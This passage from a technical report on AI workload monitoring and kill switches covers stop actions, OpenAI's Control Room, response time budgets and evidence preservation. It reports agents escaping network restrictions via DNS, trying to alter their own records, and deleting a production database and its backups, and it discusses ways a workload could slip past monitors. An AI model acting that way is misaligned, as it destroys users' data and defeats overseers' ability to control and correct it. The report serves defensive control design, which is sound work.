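Sessions that look normal to the statistical check never reach the language model, so the system misses harm that uses no extra resources. An operator can reduce this gap by also reading a random sample of sessions. A 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including any one harmful session, but if the misconduct recurs in 100 sessions, the chance of including at least one of them is 63%. ROME's violations recurred over several training runs, and OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for two months, so random sampling would have had many chances to find either. If an agent could do irreparable damage in a single session, the operator has to read every session or restrict what the agent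 can do.

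## What the stop does, and how fast

When a rule fires, the system can send a message, cut the power or do something in between. Each of these takes time, so a workload that can cause harm within seconds may finish before the stop takes effect.

### Six possible actions

The table lists the actions from mildest to most severe.

| Action | What it prevents | What it destroys | Can the operator undo it? |
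|---|---|---|---|
| Alert a person | Nothing until the person acts | Nothing | There is nothing to undo |
| Slow the workload | Some of the work it would have done | Time | Yes, at once |
| Block new requests | Further output from the model | Requests that arrive during the block | Yes, but users have to ask again |
| Pause with state saved | All further work by the job | Time, and perhaps connections to other systems | Usually |
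| End the job | All further work by the job | Work since the last checkpoint, and evidence in memory | Only by restarting from the checkpoint |
| Cut the power | All work on the machine, including programs that ignore commands | The same for every job on the machine, and perhaps half-written files | Only in part |

None of these actions reverses what the workload has already done to other systems. Even cutting the power cannot recall a published file.

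The effect of slowing the workload instead of stopping it is hard to predict. When Chen and colleagues limited their GPUs to 100 watts, the language model they were serving lost only 7% of its throughput, and an intruder's program might lose just as little. A power limit also interferes with the metric. If the system responds to a reading of 5,400 watts by capping the example server at 5,000, the reading returns to its baseline while the hidden program is still running. The monitor should therefore keep the trip active until someone clears it, regardless of later readings.

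Job-scheduling software for shared computers already offers several of the other actions. CMC-AAU, a research centre at Aalborg University in Denmark, lists separate commands for holding a job that hasn't started, suspending one that is running, resuming it, returning it to the queue and cancelling it. Altair, a scheduling software company, notes that a suspended job stops executing but still occupies memory. The job can continue from where it left off, but other jobs can't use that memory, and a power cut would erase its contents, whereas a checkpoint on disk would survive.

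There is also more than one way to end a job. Sigma2's *The Schrödinger job control facility*, a guide to running chemistry software on Norwegian supercomputers, lists one command that stops a job immediately and recovers its output files, and another that abandons the files. An operator who sets an automatic stop to use the second command may lose the best evidence of what the job was doing.

### Matching the action to the evidence

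The milder the action, the weaker the evidence needed to justify it. Rearranging the earlier condition for a worthwhile stop gives

p > C / (C + H),

where p is the probability that the alarm is real, C is the cost of acting needlessly and H is the loss that the action prevents.

Suppose that correctly stopping the earlier training job on 480 GPUs prevents a $10,000 loss. Ending the job needlessly costs up to $6,000, so ending it is worthwhile only if p is above 37.5%. A needless ten-minute pause wastes 80 GPU-hours, or $240 at the earlier price, so pausing is worthwhile if p is above 2.3%. If 3.1% of alarms are real, as in the worked example, the operator should pause the job but not end it. The pause must also be short, because after about 13 minutes the idle GPUs cost more than the pause saves on average.

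On the example server, the operator could limit power when the one-minute average is 250–500 watts above the baseline. The system could pause the job when the average is more than 500 watts above the baseline, or when a second metric also leaves its band. It would end the job only after a person, or a program that recognises training, confirmed the suspicion. These wattages are illustrative, and the operator would have to set real ones based on normal variation and the harm involved.

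The size of a departure is only a rough guide to how suspicious it is. On the L40S GPU described earlier, legitimate training raised power more than any simulated attack did. Confirmation from an independent source is a better reason to escalate than a power increase of a few hundred watts. Escalating in steps gives an intruder more time, so the first action should be a pause if the workload could do serious damage quickly.

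### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the model workloads in the company's research infrastructure and can stop them. OpenAI announced it on 9 November 2026. The system blocks new requests, the third action in the table. It does not end jobs or cut power, although news reports call it a kill switch.

The system connects the workload (the code that a researcher runs), the inference engines (models running on GPUs) and a central service that keeps a record of every job. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) gives the sequence:

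1. The job registers with the central service, names an approved safety case and receives an identifier. A safety case is a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. The job attaches its identifier to every request for model output.
3. Before answering, the engine asks the central service whether the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the service denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

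Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that the refusal applies to every model and engine the job tries to use. One engine may serve several jobs, and refusing one job lets the others continue, whereas cutting the power would stop them all.

After a stop, the job's own code keeps running but gets no more output from the models. A script that an agent had already started could presumably keep running too. Blocking requests wouldn't stop a cryptocurrency miner, which sends no requests to a model, or a training run that uses only stored text. An operator worried about those workloads needs a way to suspend or end them.

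The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI's figure of at most 35 seconds between the order to stop a job and the point at which it can make no further progress. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that reduces the load on the central service. Suppose 1,000 servers each answer 100 requests per second for a single job. Without a cache, they would send the service 100,000 permission checks per second. If each server could reuse a cached permission for 35 seconds, they would send about 29 per second, but each server could answer 3,500 more requests after the job had lost its permission. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

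Control Room is fail-closed, so the engines refuse all requests if the central service breaks down or someone disables it. At the time of the announcement, fail-closed operation covered all research on frontier models, and OpenAI expected to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days. This design prevents an agent from escaping control by attacking the service, but it makes every job depend on that service. If the service were unavailable for 0.1% of the year, a site with 1,000 example servers would lose about 70,000 GPU-hours, worth $210,000. A saboteur could also halt all the research by disabling the service.

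Control Room relies on other systems to detect problems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how OpenAI's monitoring systems find a problem, decide to stop a job and send Control Room a termination request. OpenAI is not known to base those decisions on a percentage rule for power or any other processing metric. An automatic trigger based on such a metric could send the same kind of request, but Control Room would also stop the job if the alarm were false.

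CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often Control Room has stopped jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts. According to Diario TI, nobody outside the company has verified the 35-second figure. The figure covers only research. OpenAI says the systems that serve its customers already have tools for taking models offline, but it does not say how long they take.

### The time budget

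The time from the start of an event to the end of the workload's activity has four parts:

total time = sampling + averaging + decision + enforcement.

Suppose the example server's meter gives a reading every second, the rule uses a 60-second running average, and a system as fast as Control Room carries out the stop. The table gives the longest time each part can take, first with an automatic decision and then with a person who has 30 minutes to decide.

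| Part | Automatic decision | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 1 second | 1 second |
| Averaging | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Decision | Almost none | 30 minutes |
| Enforcement | 35 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Total | 96 seconds | 31 minutes 36 seconds |

These totals ignore random variation and assume a lasting rise of more than 250 watts. Large changes use less of the averaging time. If power jumps by D watts and stays there, the running average passes the threshold after

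60 × 250 / D seconds.

The workload stops 15 seconds after a 1,000-watt jump and 50 seconds after a 300-watt jump. Requiring the average to stay out of its band for five minutes would add 300 seconds to either time.

How much this delay matters depends on the harm. The runaway accounting agent described earlier spent about $830 a minute. With the same timing, a rule based on its number of calls would have let the loop spend up to about $1,300 if the decision to stop were automatic, or $26,000 if a person made it.

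Based on the table's figures, reducing enforcement time from 35 seconds to zero would cut the automatic total by more than a third, but the human total by less than 2%. If a person has to approve every stop, the operator would save more time by helping that person decide sooner.

The 30 minutes come from OpenAI's rule on severe alerts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) applies the rule to likely violations of a critical security boundary. If the safety, security and research teams are still unsure after 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to continue.

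The 30 minutes start only when the alert arrives. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes after its monitoring first detects the concerning activity. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, an hour passes between that detection and the order to stop.

A stop in September 2026 took much longer. An agent in training got through a gap in its network restrictions by using the Domain Name System, the internet's address directory, to reach an outside chatbot. According to CIOL, the monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the relevant request, and a reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert because of confusion over whether the monitoring system should have stopped it automatically. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

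Faster enforcement would have made little difference, because the decision took nearly all the time. A better remedy is a timer that sends the stop order after 30 minutes unless an authorised person cancels it. Then the workload stops even if nobody answers the page or each team expects another to act.

### Harm that takes nine seconds

Even the automatic budget of 96 seconds is far too long for some failures. Jer Crane, the founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, reports that a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database its customers relied on, along with the backups stored on the same volume. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single request to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

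PC Gamer quotes Crane as saying that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing, when it encountered a mismatch in its login credentials. When later asked to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. PC Gamer says the story ended happily thanks to Railway's involvement. Crane blames Cursor and Railway as well as the agent, so he is not a neutral witness.

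A five per cent rule on power could not have prevented the deletion. After nine seconds, a one-minute average includes only nine seconds of any change, so the example server's power would have to rise by nearly 1,700 watts to trigger the rule, and a single short request adds almost no power. Even if the rule had triggered immediately, enforcement would have taken 35 seconds, almost four times the nine seconds available. Stopping the agent might not have helped either, because Railway's computers carried out the deletion.

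The operator has to set up protection before the action happens instead. Credentials for test work could lack permission to delete live data, and backups could be in a separate account. A cloud provider could also keep deleted data for a waiting period. A one-hour wait would be longer than the 31-minute budget, so even a person who used the full 30 minutes would have time to cancel the deletion.

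### Saving evidence before ending the job

A stop can destroy the information people need to find out whether it was justified. The monitor keeps the power readings, but they show only that something changed. The running programs, their open connections and the contents of memory are lost when the job ends.

The system can prevent most of this loss by copying what the investigators need before it ends the job. It first blocks new requests and outside connections, which limits further harm, and then suspends the job and makes the copy. If the example server's eight GPUs are H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, they hold up to 640 gigabytes. At an assumed writing speed of five gigabytes a second, copying it all takes about two minutes.

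The copy should go to storage that the workload can't write to, because the agents in OpenAI's July evaluation sometimes tried to alter their own records. It should include the metric readings from before and after the rule fired, the running programs, the commands the agent issued and the exact version of the rule. Without the version, nobody can tell later whether the workload was abnormal or the baseline was out of date.

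### Who may restart the workload

The monitor that OpenAI built for long agent sessions leaves this decision to the user. The user knows the task best and can clear false alarms quickly, but also wants the task finished. If an intruder using a stolen account triggered the alarm, the intruder may be the one asked to decide.

An operator could let users resume after a slowdown or a first pause, but require approval from someone outside the project if the stop triggers a second time or ends the job. The approver should have to record a cause. "No fault found" is an acceptable entry, but several in a row suggest that the baseline is wrong or that investigators are missing something.

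Whatever caused the stop should also be fixed as part of the restart. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says it soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed each workload. Some workloads resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure environments.

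OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models again after the September incident. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. In July, the agents got out again a day after evaluations resumed, even though the known weaknesses had been fixed. The first hours after a restart therefore deserve closer monitoring than usual.

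A restart alone can trigger the rule, because power stays low while the job loads its data. The separate baseline for this loading period needs a time limit, so that nobody can leave the server on it.

### Testing whether the stop works

A status message is poor proof that a job has stopped. On Microsoft's help forum, Sanjeet (2025) described a background request to an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure cloud whose status was "cancelled" but changed to "completed" a few minutes later, with the full answer available. A volunteer moderator called this a known limitation. This is one user's report from July 2025, and Microsoft may have changed the behaviour since.

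A better test is to measure the stop's effect. If the example server's job has ended, power should fall from 5,000 watts towards the idle level of about 1,580, and the token count should stop rising. The meter that triggered the stop can therefore also confirm it. After a block on new requests, power is less conclusive because the job's own code may still be running, so the monitor should check that the models have stopped producing tokens for that job.

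The system also needs a second action in case the first fails. CMC-AAU's guide gives users another command to try if a job doesn't respond to the cancel command. For a tripwire, the second action should be automatic. If power is still above 2,000 watts one minute after the order to end the job, the system could cut the power supply.

The harmless 300-watt program suggested earlier for testing the rule can also serve as a drill for the whole chain, if the operator times each step from the first extra watt to the last token. Even if 30 drills all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of thumb used earlier for false alarms. Running the drills just before planned stops would keep them from interrupting much work. Meta's Llama 3 run had 47 planned stops in 54 days.

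Drills should also cover monitoring failures, because a system designed to fail closed may fail open if it has never been tested. Someone should disconnect the meter, switch off the central service and block the network path between them, then check that the workload responds as intended.

### Keeping the stop out of the workload's reach

OpenAI put Control Room's check in the inference engines rather than in research code, which many teams write and often change. A stop that relied on research code could fail because of an ordinary bug. The research infrastructure has far fewer versions of the inference software, and every request for model output has to pass through that software, so the check works even when an experiment's own code is broken.

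This protection doesn't cover engines that don't perform the check. Diario TI reports that OpenAI continuously scans for such engines, whether started by accident or on purpose, using both AI agents and ordinary programs. CIOL points out that no independent security assessment has shown that the company has closed every way around the system.

The stop should also not depend on services that the workload can overload. If a stop order had to pass through a server like the one OpenAI's agents overloaded in early July, agents could block it unintentionally. A separate network for monitoring and control would avoid this.

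Some engineers want the stop to be independent of software. TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware* reports a September 2025 talk by Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware. He said that much safety work assumes that the hardware is secure and that people can pull the plug. He called for kill switches in AI clusters and for telemetry that can detect abnormal behaviour, both built into the hardware.

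A remotely controlled switch on the example server's power supply is a simple version of this idea. It works whatever software the server is running, as long as the workload can't access the switch's controls. Cutting the power also loses unsaved work and evidence, so it should happen only after the other actions have failed.

### What official guidance asks for

In May 2026, CISA, the United States' civilian cybersecurity agency, the National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* (CISA, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre says the guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate AI agents.

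TinyFish, a company that sells agent software, quotes its main instruction, which is that organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly and plan for this by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". That supports pausing a job before ending it and keeping backups where an agent can't delete them. Like ITPro's account of the kill-switch bills before Congress, the instruction gives no metric or threshold, and it sets no time limit for stopping an agent.

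The 30-minute decision window and the 35-second maximum are OpenAI's own figures, so another operator has no reason to adopt them before working out how quickly its own workloads could do harm.
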